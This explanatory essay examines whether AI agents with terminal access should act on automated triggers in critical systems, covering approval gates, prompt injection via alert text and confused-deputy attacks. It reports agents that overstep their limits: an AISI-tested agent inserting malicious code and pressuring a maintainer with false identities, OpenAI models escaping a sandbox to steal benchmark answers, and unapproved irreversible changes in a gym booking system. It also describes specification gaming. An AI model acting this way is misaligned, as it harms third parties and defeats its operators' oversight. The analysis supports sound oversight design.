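# Should AI agents with terminal access run commands on automated triggers in critical systems?

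## How an event becomes a command

An AI agent is a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", in the words of the programmer Simon Willison, whose definition *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts. The model chooses an action, a program around the model carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again. Companies use such agents to write code and, increasingly, to look after running computer systems, for example by finding out why a website has slowed down or why a nightly backup failed.

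The most useful tool for that work is a terminal. Terminal access lets an agent run shell commands, the typed instructions administrators use to list files, restart programs and delete directories. The commands run with the rights of some account on the machine, and those rights can be broad. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* that agents installed on a user's own machine, such as the open-source OpenClaw, hold the full privileges of whoever launched them.

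Most people start an agent by typing a request. An event trigger instead starts the agent in response to an alert, a pattern in a log, a support ticket, a proposed code change or a scheduled time. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026 by the Australian Signals Directorate and five co-authoring agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, also calls the conditions on which an agent acts "triggers".

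This arrangement becomes contentious when the commands run on a critical system, one whose failure endangers people, an essential service or an organisation's survival. Engineers and security agencies disagree about which commands an agent may run there before a human has seen them, which events may trigger them, and what authority the agent should have.

### From alert to shell

Suppose a database server's disk passes 95% full at 3 a.m. A monitoring program finds that disk usage has crossed a threshold an engineer set months ago, and it sends an alert. Such an alert usually wakes someone, but in this case it starts an agent.

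Connecting an alert to an agent that can run commands is simple. Anthropic documents one way to do it with its coding agent, Claude Code. A saved task gets its own web address and a secret token. The monitoring tool posts the alert text to that address, which starts a new session that can run shell commands. The session works in a cloud environment on a copy of the company's code, and in Anthropic's example it ends with a proposed fix for the on-call engineer to review. An operations agent may instead work directly on the live server.

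Before the event reaches the model, it passes through a filter that Pirch and colleagues, who traced the path through OpenClaw and similar agents, call the gateway. The gateway checks who may contact the agent, using a list of accounts, a pairing procedure or a particular web address. This check does not examine the content. Because the monitoring tool is a legitimate sender, its alert can pass even when it includes a log line that a stranger caused the server to write.

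Next the runtime, the ordinary software around the model, assembles the prompt. In the execution model that Pirch and colleagues describe, it builds a system prompt from the agent's identity, relevant memories, tool list, skill descriptions and session context. The event itself becomes the user prompt, which would normally be a person's request. Anthropic separates instructions from the event more clearly. An operator writes the assignment in advance, and the alert arrives in a block labelled as untrusted data, with a note that the model should follow no instructions inside it unless the assignment says so. The label is there because of the risk of prompt injection, in which the agent treats text in its input as instructions although its operator did not write it. Anthropic adds that the saved assignment does not count as approval for anything the agent does during the run, because it is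 not live input from a person.

The model then outputs text that names a tool and its arguments, such as the shell tool with a command that lists how full each disk is. Nothing on the server has changed yet. The runtime parses the text, may pass it through a permission gate, and hands the command to the shell. The order of these steps matters, and Zhang and colleagues warn of gates that come after the side effect they should have prevented.

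The operating system then checks whether the account is allowed to perform that operation on that file, regardless of why the command was issued or who thought of it. An agent that runs as root, the administrator's account, passes almost every such check. Approval and permission are therefore separate conditions, and Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, a commercial operations agent, needs both before it acts.

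After the command runs, the runtime appends its output to the list of messages and the model chooses again, until it signals that it has finished or reaches a step limit. Meanwhile, the command's effects can trigger new events. For example, compressing a large batch of files can keep the processor busy and slow queries, which trips a second alert that may start a second agent. Anthropic opens an independent session for each code-repository event. If an alerting system did the same, the first run's side effect would reach the second run as a new incident, unless someone had given the two runs a shared memory. More generally, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, a survey of automation in running online services, that operational actions change both the system and the evidence for later decisions, and that their side effects may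 amplify an incident.

| Step | Who wrote the text | Where a human can stand |
|---|---|---|
| Event | An engineer wrote the alert's template and a program fills in the values; outsiders may have written any log line or ticket inside it | Beforehand, choosing which events may start the agent |
| Filter | An administrator wrote the rules | Beforehand |
| Prompt | The operator wrote the instructions; the event's text joins them | Beforehand |
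| Model's choice | The model | During the run, watching and able to interrupt |
| Command | The model, through code that the runtime's developers wrote | At an approval gate, where the command waits until a human allows or denies it |
| Permission check | An administrator set the account's rights | Beforehand, or when the agent asks for temporary access |
| Effect | Programs on the server write the output | Afterwards, with an audit and, where possible, an undo |
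| New events | Monitoring programs, again with whatever text they quote | At the switch that turns the trigger off |

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend three kinds of control points: interruption during the task, mandatory approval for decisions, and auditing and reversal afterwards. Someone who sets a threshold or an account's rights is deciding about a class of cases, months ahead. Only the person asked to approve a command, or a very quick observer of the session, sees the actual command before it runs.

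### Scripts and agents

Automation has long run without a human present. Cron, the standard scheduler on Unix systems, runs a fixed command at a fixed time. A runbook, the procedure for handling a known kind of incident, can be a page of instructions for an engineer or code that runs by itself, for example to compress every log older than a week when the disk is more than 90% full. A script like this can be badly wrong and delete the wrong directory every night for a year, but a colleague can read it before it runs and see everything it can do.

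No such list exists for an agent. Zhao and colleagues write the agent's decision at time t as

dₜ ~ π(Bₜ, O₀:ₜ, Gₜ, Kₜ, T, P), where, if dₜ is an action, it must lie in Aₜ(allowed).

Here B is the agent's current view of the possible causes, O everything it has observed so far, G the map of which services depend on which, K its stored knowledge, T its tools, and P its policies and permissions. The decision can be a query, a test, an action, a call for help or a stop. The sign ~ means the agent draws its decision from a probability distribution, so the same alert on the same server can lead to different commands. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that seemingly identical prompts may produce different actions because of randomness in the model or small differences in context.

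The last term of the formula, the set of actions allowed without a new human decision, is the part that someone can settle before the event. For a scripted runbook, that set is a handful of commands, and fixed rules determine which ones run. For an agent with an open shell, it is every command that the gate and the account's rights allow, most of which nobody has considered. Running the agent on a schedule, such as every night at two, makes its start time predictable but not the commands it will run.

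This flexibility is also the reason to use an agent. Zhao and colleagues argue that fixed rules and manual scripts are insufficient for many investigations in large online services, where components come and go and a fault in one place shows up as a symptom in another. Some designs combine rules with agents. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines* (2026) describes a system that handles known failures with deterministic rules and reserves agents for incidents whose diagnosis depends on context. Before a repair runs, a policy gate determines whether a human must confirm it.

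### Four responses to a full disk

The urgency of a disk that is 95% full depends partly on how fast it is filling. On a one-terabyte disk, the last 5% is 50 gigabytes, which lasts two days at a gigabyte an hour and 50 minutes at a gigabyte a minute. For PostgreSQL, a widely used database, *Disk Full Failure* in the official documentation says that a full data disk does not corrupt the data, though it may stop useful work. The danger is that the server may be unable to write to the write-ahead log, the record of changes from which it recovers after a crash. If that happens, the server crashes and goes into recovery, as the PostgreSQL Wiki explains. GitLab's *PostgreSQL*, a runbook for the software company's own servers, opens with "Don't panic" and says the database should start again once there is space.

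An agent that has looked at the server could respond in at least four ways. From the easiest to undo to the hardest:

1. **Report.** The agent measures which directories are growing and writes to the on-call engineer. There is nothing to undo, and the price is time.
2. **Compress old logs.** Decompression restores the files exactly, provided that there is room for them and that no program needed them in the meantime.
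3. **Enlarge the disk.** In Amazon's cloud this is a one-way step. AWS's *How do I increase or decrease the size of my EBS volume?* explains that a disk can grow but not shrink, so that going back means creating a smaller disk and migrating the data. Nor can the operator cancel a request after submitting it, according to AWS's *Modify an Amazon EBS volume using Elastic Volumes operations*. The likely harm is a larger bill.
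4. **Delete files that look unused.** Without a backup there is no way back.

How hard an action is to undo doesn't determine how much harm it can do. Enlarging the disk is harder to undo than compressing logs, yet many administrators would worry about it less. Even a report can lead to an outage if nobody reads it until eight, when any of the other three actions would have prevented it.

The fourth response is risky because files that "look unused" may be essential. PostgreSQL kept its write-ahead log in a directory called pg_xlog until version 10, when the developers renamed it pg_wal. According to PostgreSQL's *Release Notes*, they did so because users had mistaken the contents for inessential log files, deleted them and lost data irrecoverably. GitLab's runbook calls removing old files from that directory by hand "extremely hazardous", because the loss of one needed file leaves the server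 unable to recover. The same runbook mentions a file named DO_NOT_MOVE_THIS_FILE, which engineers may delete in an emergency to free some space. A person or model that went by names alone could delete a needed log file and keep the one meant for emergency deletion.

At least one agent has actually taken the fourth course. *Deploy, Calibrate, Monitor, Heal* (Mukkolakkal, 2026) describes an agent that looks after a cluster of machines running Elasticsearch, a search database. The cluster had been unreachable for 18 hours when a critical alert started the agent. Using a root shell on the physical hosts, the agent found a disk 85% full. It deleted 347 gigabytes across two hosts, having identified the files as stale data from Cassandra, a different database. Disk use fell to 2%, and Kubernetes, the software that assigns programs to machines, brought all 15 components back within minutes. If the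 data really was stale, this was a fast and correct repair of a fault that few people would have written a rule for. The paper does not describe how the agent established that nobody needed the data. It is also one author's account of his own system, and although he calls the deployment production, the cluster is labelled "elasticsearch-benchmark".

### Three levels of authority

An agent on a given server can have very different levels of authority. At the lowest level, it can only read, so it measures directories, searches logs and reports what it finds. At the next level, it proposes a specific command, such as compressing a named directory, and runs it only if an engineer approves. At the highest level, it runs the command without asking and reports afterwards. One agent can have all three levels at once for different commands. For example, it might compress logs without asking but need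 approval to delete files.

Zhao and colleagues use a finer scale of five levels, defined by the strongest thing a system does without a new human decision. L0 ranks or classifies data it receives, L1 advises, and L2 runs its own read-only investigation. L3 carries out a limited action after explicit approval. L4 acts alone, but takes only reversible actions that humans approved in advance. It must first try them on a small part of the system, and there must be a switch to stop everything. Acting and reporting is therefore wider than L4. For example, it includes an agent that may delete whatever it judges stale, which fits none of the five levels.

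Of the 22 audited systems based on language models, 14 only advised, six investigated with read-only access, and two could make changes, both within narrow limits. The audit covered research papers and industrial systems that were described in enough detail. It graded systems by what their developers had evaluated, so the counts do not show what companies are using.

A limit on an agent's authority is only as reliable as the mechanism that enforces it. A shell is not inherently read-only, so a prompt instruction to change nothing works only if the model obeys it. Pirch and colleagues found that the agents they studied keep security guidance as instructions in text files, which later input can override. An account without write permission is more reliable, as is a tool that provides measurements without shell access.

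### Production IT and operational technology

The database server in the example is part of ordinary production IT, the machines that run websites and payment services or store company records. Operational technology means computers that monitor or control physical equipment, as in power, water and manufacturing. Whether a system is critical doesn't depend on which of these categories it belongs to. A hospital's patient database is critical even though it is IT, and the thermostat in a factory canteen is not critical even though it is operational technology.

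Some effects on physical equipment can't be undone the way a deleted file can be restored from a backup. For example, a waterworks can't recall water that has left the plant with the wrong dose of chlorine. Restarts also carry different risks. A minute's interruption may lose an online shop some orders, whereas a pump may keep running or stop while its controller is down. Suppose the full disk belongs to a server that supplies the readings a waterworks uses to set the chlorine dose. Even the third response, enlarging the disk, could interrupt those readings, because some older types of cloud machine must be stopped before their main disk can be enlarged, according to AWS.

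## The case for letting the agent act at once

The database server's disk is filling at a gigabyte a minute and will be full 50 minutes after the alert. An engineer might need 20 of those minutes to wake up, log in and read the agent's findings before approving anything. If the service is already down, its users wait too. People who favour autonomous mode, in which an agent executes first and reports afterwards, think this wait often does more harm than good.

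Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations*, a guide to the Azure SRE Agent, gives an everyday example. At 3:47 a.m. an alert fires for high memory use on a production server. The agent finds that memory use has climbed for two hours to 94%, that there has been no recent software release, and that a stored note says a restart fixed a similar incident. With only the restart left to do, the agent waits for someone to press a button if it is in review mode, but restarts the server immediately if it is in autonomous mode.

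A script could restart the server even faster than an agent, but only if somebody had foreseen the incident. A list of pre-approved fixes has the same weakness, since it may not include a fix for the current fault.

Mehta (2026), an engineering manager at Microsoft, argues in *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment* that if every meaningful action needs approval, "the human is still operating the system one click at a time". Mehta wants to make many more actions safe enough to run unattended by placing the controls where the agent can't reach them. For now, though, Mehta's team lets the agent read freely in production but holds every change for human approval and blocks deletions. The team is still building the guard that would score each change by its operation, its target and the evidence for it.

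Practitioners outside the companies that sell these agents also report successes. The IT blogger msandbu (2026), in *Getting started with Azure SRE agent and some success stories*, describes a customer whose website showed visitors only an error page while the operations team was on holiday. After a long search through the logs had found nothing, the agent traced the fault to an expired security certificate that had failed to renew automatically. A couple of months later, the same customer's virtual desktops stopped working because a storage account was full, and this time msandbu let the agent carry out the repairs on its own. In both cases, however, a person started the agent, and msandbu had the diagnosis and a list of actions before giving permission, so neither is an example of an alert leading to an unreviewed change.

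### What the vendors measured

AWS sells a competing product, the DevOps Agent. According to InfoQ's *AWS Announces General Availability of DevOps Agent for Automated Incident Investigation*, the agent starts investigating as soon as an alarm fires, without human prompting. AWS says customers and partners in the preview reported up to 75% shorter time to resolution, 80% faster investigations and 94% accuracy in finding root causes. "Up to" describes the best case, and AWS doesn't give a sample size or explain who judged whether a root cause was correct.

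The customer stories that AWS publishes alongside the figures are more informative. Western Governors University resolved a disruption in 28 minutes instead of an estimated two hours, a 77% improvement. Zenchef, a restaurant software company, finished an investigation in 20 to 30 minutes that it thinks would have taken one to two hours by hand. Both comparisons rest on a guess about how long people would have needed. Both also concern investigation, and Zenchef's team then passed the findings to the responsible engineer. An agent with read-only access could have saved the same amount of time, so these stories are weak evidence that agents should also make changes without being asked.

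Microsoft's *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (2026) reports that the company's agent has processed more than 1.5 million incidents across over 3,000 internal services, with "up to 50%" resolved without human intervention. Microsoft does not define "resolved". If Mehta's rule that every change needs approval applies to those services, many of the incidents must have ended without any change, perhaps because the alert was false or the fault cleared by itself. If some teams work under looser rules, the figure would be stronger evidence for letting the agent act at once, but Microsoft does not break it down.

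Microsoft earlier claimed a more dramatic improvement, with Azure SRE Agent taking three minutes to mitigate an incident in Azure App Service, a web hosting product, compared with an average of 40.5 hours for humans alone. FORSMILE's *Microsoftの運用AI「Azure SRE Agent」* (2026), a Japanese review of the company's statements, notes that Microsoft does not say whether the two numbers cover the same kinds of incident. It also found that Microsoft described 35,000 incidents as "mitigated" in March and the same number as "handled autonomously" in April, while its figure for engineering time saved rose from 20,000 hours to 50,000.

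In April 2026 an engineer writing for Microsoft demonstrated an agent responding to an alert and repairing the fault without human involvement. The engineer set up a test shop in which one service had too little processor time to start. An alert fired within five minutes, and the agent had the cluster healthy again in about eight. The agent found three more programs that were short of processor time, so it changed the settings of all four, including a database. This was a controlled test, and the fault could be fixed by adding resources. The engineer had also given the agent broader permissions than the post recommends for production, and advises using autonomous mode only for "narrow, trusted incident paths".

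### When Azure SRE Agent asks first

In Azure SRE Agent, an operator writes incident response plans that specify which incidents they cover and how the agent should handle them. Each plan and each scheduled task has its own run mode, either Review or Autonomous. In Review mode, only an administrator of the agent can approve a change.

The agent can run any command in Azure's command-line tool that its account's permissions allow, such as resizing a machine or granting someone an access role, unless Microsoft blocks the command. Microsoft blocks deletions and every command for Key Vault, the service where customers store passwords and keys. A new agent can only read until somebody gives it more rights. The agent also does not change any resource that an administrator has locked as read-only.

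In Review mode, the Approve and Deny buttons appear only for operations on Azure infrastructure. The agent can send emails, post to Microsoft Teams and query external data sources without approval. An operator can add rules for individual tools, including the terminal, but the labels can mislead. Under Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies*, a rule labelled "Ask" pauses for a human in Review, but in Autonomous the software approves the request itself. A rule labelled "Allow" runs the tool at once, even in Review. To require human approval for one dangerous command in an otherwise autonomous plan, the operator needs a hook, a custom check that takes priority over both the rules and the run mode.

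Microsoft's default setting for incident response plans moved towards autonomy during 2026. Microsoft listed the default as Review in March and as Autonomous by June, and its *Run Modes* still listed Autonomous in late October.

| Setting | March 2026 | June and late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Default for an incident response plan | Review | Autonomous |
| Default for a scheduled task | Autonomous | Autonomous |
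| Agent-wide mode, set to Review in a new agent | Upper limit for every plan and task | Used only where a plan or task has no mode of its own |
| Microsoft's advice for production incidents | Review | Review |

The third row matters as much as the first. In March, a new agent's Review setting restricted every plan and task until someone raised it. Since June, that setting has been only a fallback, so a plan set to Autonomous runs that way whatever the agent-wide mode. Someone who connects an alert today and accepts the default settings gets autonomous mode for that alert, although the agent still can't change anything without write permission. According to Microsoft's *Create an incident response plan in Azure SRE Agent*, connecting an incident platform for the first time automatically creates a plan, so users have a mode to check before anyone has written a plan. In November, Microsoft added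 more ways to start the agent and still named run modes and tool policies as the controls.

Microsoft's advice differs from its defaults. The company still recommends Review for production incidents and security alerts, and suggests watching the agent's proposals for two to four weeks before switching a trigger to Autonomous.

### Attacks that move faster than approval

The argument from speed is strongest for security alerts, because an intruder can use the time a reviewer takes. *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, an opinion piece published by The Cipher Brief in May 2026, sets out this argument most fully. It argues that however quickly AI gathers the facts, a defence that relies on a person to decide runs at human speed, while an attacker who has automated that decision does not have to wait. Human review can therefore be both a safeguard and a disadvantage. The piece limits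 the argument to a specific class of decisions, with humans still making most of the others.

According to the Zero Day Clock, a tracker that cybersecurity researchers maintain, the average time from the disclosure of a software vulnerability to the first observed attack using it fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. The researchers project that it will fall below an hour by the end of 2026 and below a minute by 2028. A 20-minute approval would take up 1.4% of a one-day window and a third of a one-hour window, and it would last 20 times as long as a one-minute window.

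So at the speed already observed, approval is a small part of the problem, and it would become a large part only if the projection holds. The clock also measures how soon anyone exploits a newly published flaw, which is a good reason to install security updates faster. It does not measure how many minutes a company has once an intruder is inside its network, which is the number that matters for an agent responding to an alert.

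Some defenders have nonetheless concluded that agents should act without waiting for a human. IT Brew's *Will humans always be in the loop?* (2026) reports that Emma Smith, who heads information security at Vodafone, argued at the RSAC security conference in March that companies already rely least on controls that depend on human behaviour. She also argued that a human in the loop is no long-term solution for large-scale operations. Shaun Khalfan, her counterpart at PayPal, said his company had dropped human-led defence in "some high-confidence use cases". Neither runs a business that sells such agents, so their views are stronger evidence than those of Google Cloud's Francis deSouza, who said on the same panel that human review of many defence processes is too slow. David Boda, the security chief of Nationwide Building Society, would not let an agent lead his defence today, but he sees it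 as his job to make that possible later.

Another opinion piece, Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity’s Economics Are Broken. Automation Alone Won’t Fix It*, attributes slow responses in many organisations to a lack of authority to act. Participants in simulated attacks hesitate under pressure, and the piece recommends giving clear mandates in advance, which could go to a night-shift analyst as easily as to an agent.

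Advocates of letting agents act at once usually have small actions in mind. Computer Weekly's *Assume autonomy* calls the delay for validation and escalation a weakness, but says autonomous actions should be tightly scoped and quick to reverse. In IT-Online's *Security teams can give AI more room to act* (2026), Sasha Slankamenac, who leads the AI practice at the technology firm Dariel, gives the examples of isolating a single laptop and blocking a web domain known to be malicious. He points out that firewalls have blocked traffic automatically for years. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* says that AI leaves defenders less time to respond, and suggests running several response playbooks in parallel "at machine speed". It would keep human oversight for high-impact decisions and limit autonomous actions to narrow, reversible, pre-approved ones. The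 speed of attacks is therefore a good reason to let an agent isolate a laptop at once, but a much weaker reason to give it an open shell on a production server.

### When waiting costs more than it saves

A little arithmetic shows where the line might fall. Let c be the cost of the outage per minute and d the delay for approval in minutes. Let p be the chance that the agent takes a harmful action without review, q the chance that it does so with review, and L the loss from one such action. Acting at once has an expected cost of p × L. Waiting costs c × d for the delay, plus q × L for the harmful actions that the reviewer lets through. Acting at once is cheaper if

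c × d > (p − q) × L.

The difference p − q is the share of incidents in which review prevents harm. Suppose an outage costs $1,000 a minute and approval takes 20 minutes, so waiting costs $20,000. If a harmful action would cost $5 million, the agent should act at once only if p − q is below 0.4%. If the harmful action would cost $100,000, the threshold is 20%.

Those 20 minutes are an assumption. In a timeline Microsoft drew up for its agent, the investigation ends 2 to 10 minutes after the alert and a human approves the proposal at 10 to 15 minutes. That suggests a wait of about five minutes when somebody is available, but a proposal made at 3 a.m. may sit unread until 8 a.m.

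| Delay for approval | Act at once if p − q is below (L = $5 million) | Act at once if p − q is below (L = $100,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.1% | 5% |
| 20 minutes | 0.4% | 20% |
| 60 minutes | 1.2% | 60% |
| 5 hours | 6% | Any value |

The loss from a wrong action matters at least as much as the delay. A mistaken restart may cost a few thousand dollars, while a mistaken deletion may destroy the company's customer records, so it can be right for an agent to do the first without approval but not the second. Slankamenac's rule is to decide what to automate by its consequences. He thinks some businesses could accept that one or two percent of an agent's immediate actions are mistakes that someone reverses by hand. At a 2% error rate, a delay for review that costs $20,000 is worthwhile only if a mistake would cost more than $1 million, even if the reviewer would catch every mistake. Isolating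 the wrong laptop costs far less than that.

Everything also depends on how good the reviewer is. If tired engineers approve whatever they see, p equals q, and the delay buys nothing.

Estimating p − q is harder than using it. At RSAC, Randall Degges of the software company Snyk proposed logging the agent's decisions and counting how often a human would have made the same call. But an agent that agrees with its reviewers 99% of the time still disagrees with them on 1% of decisions, more than twice the 0.4% limit. Some of those disagreements will be harmless, and the agent and its reviewers will sometimes agree on a wrong decision. Microsoft's observation period of two to four weeks is also too short to give a reliable estimate. An alert that fires once a day would produce only 14 to 28 proposals in that time, and a fault that occurs four times in a thousand would most likely not appear among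 them.

The inequality also assumes that the agent's action ends the outage. If it works only half the time, acting 20 minutes earlier saves about $10,000 on average. In addition, c can be zero when the alert fires. The database server with 50 minutes of disk space left is still serving its users, so a 20-minute wait may cost nothing. Early warning weakens the case for autonomy because it leaves time to ask for approval.

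Neither c nor L includes harm to other people. A hospital that counts only its own money will set both too low, because patients suffer while its records are offline (c) and if an agent corrupts those records (L). Adding a monetary value for these harms would help, though the patients have no say in that value.

Nobody can say in advance how large some losses could get. Multiplying the chance of an incident by the average loss, L, treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $5 billion like a certain loss of $5 million, but a company may survive losing $5 million and not $5 billion. At a waterworks or on a power grid, engineers may be unable to estimate L because the average depends mostly on rare events that nobody has yet seen. Treating incidents one at a time also ignores the risk that arises when thousands of services rely on the same agent. If the agent misreads a common alert, it could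 run the same harmful command in many places before the first report reaches a human.

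## The case for human approval of high-impact commands

When nobody can estimate how much damage a wrong command could do, an organisation can require a human to approve the command before the agent runs it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies recommend this in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them "broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems". The agencies wrote the guidance partly for operators of critical infrastructure. It is their five countries' first guidance specifically on agentic AI, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's note *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026). Unlike the EU AI Act, it is not legally binding.

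The agencies want a human to approve any action where a mistake could do serious harm, such as resetting a system, deleting critical records or sending traffic outside the organisation's network. Requests to delete logs or audit records should stay in quarantine until a human has reviewed them. To find other actions that need safeguards, operators should rate each action by its potential impact, its likelihood and how easily they could reverse it.

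The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. On the database server, an agent that mistakes the write-ahead log for stale data will also rate deleting it as harmless, so it would skip approval when approval matters most.

### Four premises and a full disk

The agencies do not present their reasoning as a single argument, but one can rebuild it from four premises:

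1. Nobody can list in advance every command that an agent with a shell might run.
2. Some of those commands do damage that nobody can undo.
3. The agent may behave unexpectedly.
4. A person has to answer for the damage.

The conclusion is that a person should see a high-impact command before it runs.

The first reason for human approval is that a shell gives an agent an open-ended set of commands. To prevent deletions on a database server, an engineer might block rm, the standard command for removing files. The agent could still truncate a file to nothing, overwrite it with another, or write a short script that deletes it. The agencies warn that lists of permitted commands can be incomplete or outdated, and that agents may chain tools together in unanticipated ways. A check at the moment of action catches what a list misses, but only if the gate identifies the unlisted command as dangerous.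 The safest solution is to let a short list of commands through and hold everything else, though much of what the agent proposes will then wait for an engineer. This reason no longer applies if an operator replaces the shell with a few fixed tools, such as one that compresses a named directory.

The premise about irreversible damage is true of deleting a write-ahead log without a backup. However, a backup would make the deletion reversible, and human approval would not. Restoring a backup can also do harm. If an agent restores last night's copy of a database, for example, it discards every order that customers have placed since. In *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, the Australian Signals Directorate asks for human approval before an agent restores a system or rolls back data, even though people usually do these things to undo a mistake.

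As an example of unexpected behaviour, the agencies describe an agent told to maximise uptime, which might disable security updates because they require restarts. They call this specification gaming, meaning that the agent achieves the stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose. An agent told to bring disk use below 90% could clear the alert by deleting the write-ahead log or switching off the logging that fills the disk.

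There is now evidence that agents exceed their instructions. The Eurasia Review opinion piece *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes tests in July 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which agents took unauthorised actions against real projects or people in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the investigators found no resulting harm. In October, two of the six agencies and the US standards body NIST called such events "control incidents" when neither an operator nor an attacker directed them.

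The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards, so 10 in 122 can't be used as the failure rate of an agent that manages disks. The premise is only that an agent *may* misbehave, but the comparison of harms in the last section depends on how often it does. The possibility alone is enough to justify a 20-minute wait if a wrong command could destroy an organisation, but not if the worst outcome is an unnecessary restart.

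The remaining concern is accountability. The agencies warn that when one agent plans, another retrieves information and a third executes, it becomes difficult to determine which of them caused an error. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says in a blog post, reprinted by New Business, that humans remain accountable for deciding to deploy an agent, the access they gave it, the safeguards around it and the consequences. Before connecting an agent to real systems, an organisation should settle who owns it, approves its access, monitors it, reviews incidents and can stop it. Those people also need the power and the incentive to intervene.

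This premise supports the conclusion less than it seems to. A company is already accountable for a nightly script that deletes the wrong directory, even though nobody approves each run. Naming an owner in advance would establish the same accountability for an agent. Approval adds a record that a particular engineer saw a particular command, but that record can misplace the blame, because it identifies whoever approved the command at 3 a.m. and not the manager who gave the agent a root shell. The NCSC's list explicitly covers the manager's decisions.

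The case for human approval rests mainly on the combination of an unrestricted shell, irreversible damage and an agent that nobody can fully predict. Each is a matter of degree, and the operator can change at least the first two.

### The patching agent and the confused deputy

The agencies illustrate the danger with an agent that has broad write access to files on a company's devices so that it can install security patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply the patch everywhere "and while you are at it, please clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it, even though the insider is not in the privileged IT group. Firewall logs show who connected to the network, so the insider may have destroyed evidence of an intrusion.

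Security engineers call this pattern a confused deputy. Someone with few rights gets a more privileged program to do what they could not do directly. The patching agent fits this definition, though the agencies use the term for a different scenario, in which an attacker compromises a minor tool connected to a procurement agent and then uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every step.

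Confused deputy vulnerabilities existed before language models, and developers can usually fix them. David C, a technical director at the NCSC, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models are different because they are "inherently confusable". A model receives its instructions and data as one stream of text, with no built-in boundary between them, and predicts what comes next. David C concludes that developers can only reduce the risk, and that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

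David C also recommends a simple rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's level. The patching agent would then be unable to delete the logs, because the insider could not delete them. The rule is much harder to apply to an alert. If the alert about the full disk quotes a line that a stranger caused the server to write, the agent would have only a stranger's rights and could not repair anything.

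Human approval would protect the firewall logs only if the reviewer noticed that the request included deleting them. A reviewer asked to approve patching several thousand devices and cleaning up afterwards might well accept. The agencies therefore also advise operators to isolate agents in enclaves with no write access to logs, which protects the logs even if nobody notices the deletion request.

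Both pieces of advice about logs would make it harder for an agent to fix a full disk on the database server. Deleting old logs is one of the most common fixes, and many companies have a script that does it every night, but an agent would have to wait for approval. Without write access, it could not even compress the logs, since compression replaces the original files. An operator could reasonably protect the records of who did what and let the agent compress a program's debugging output, but the agencies do not make that distinction.

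### Applying the advice after two incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to obtain the solution to the benchmark they were attempting. In its response on 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations to begin with lower-risk uses of agents, keep human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions, and expand autonomy only as their confidence and assurance measures mature. It added that they should be able to review what an agent did and reverse it where necessary. The Directorate did not tell organisations to stop using agents, which it said could become a "powerful force multiplier" for cyber defenders, and it noted that OpenAI had not used its usual safeguards in the test.

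The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* allows some unattended action in critical infrastructure. It advises operators to use automated triage to analyse security logs from internet-facing services, and to use automated responses that someone has approved in advance and scoped narrowly. Such a response could be a fixed script with no agent involved.

A much smaller incident in August is more troublesome for the agencies' approach. ABC News reported that an AI assistant made unapproved changes in an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed, and that it removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted specification gaming and advised individuals to keep a human in the loop, particularly where an agent deals with third-party services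 or other users.

Booking a gym class is a very low-risk task, so limiting agents to low-risk tasks would not have prevented the incident. Requiring approval only for system resets and deletions of critical records might not have prevented it either. The risk came from one action within the task, and it fell on someone who had never agreed to use the agent. Operators therefore need to classify individual actions by risk, as the May guidance recommends, and include the risk to people who don't use the agent.

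### Against any fully autonomous agent

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) goes further than the agencies. It defines fully autonomous agents as systems that can write and execute their own code beyond predefined constraints, and argues that nobody should build them.

Mitchell and colleagues' scale of agent autonomy has five levels. At the lowest, the model's output has no influence on what the program does next. At the next three, the model picks between two paths, then chooses a tool and its arguments, then decides whether to continue and with which step. At the highest, it writes and runs new code. Below that level, developers control the code the agent can use, so they can, for example, block communication with third parties. An agent that writes its own code can cause breaches the developers did not foresee. Mitchell and colleagues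 add that individually safe operations can combine into a harmful one, and that an agent might devise a process that overrides a guardrail.

"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" compares benefits and risks for 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety, using research literature and companies' descriptions of their products. It finds that risks to safety, security and privacy rise with autonomy. Some benefits, such as efficiency, can rise too, yet the paper finds "no clear benefit" in full autonomy. That conclusion is difficult to accept when a service goes down at night with a fault no script covers, because an agent that can write a repair might restore it hours earlier than if it waited for approval. The comparison is also qualitative, so it cannot show whether the added risk outweighs the benefit of restoring service sooner.

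In 1980, computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error. The example supports human review, but those people had a second source of information, which an engineer lacks when approving a deletion after reading only the agent's own summary.

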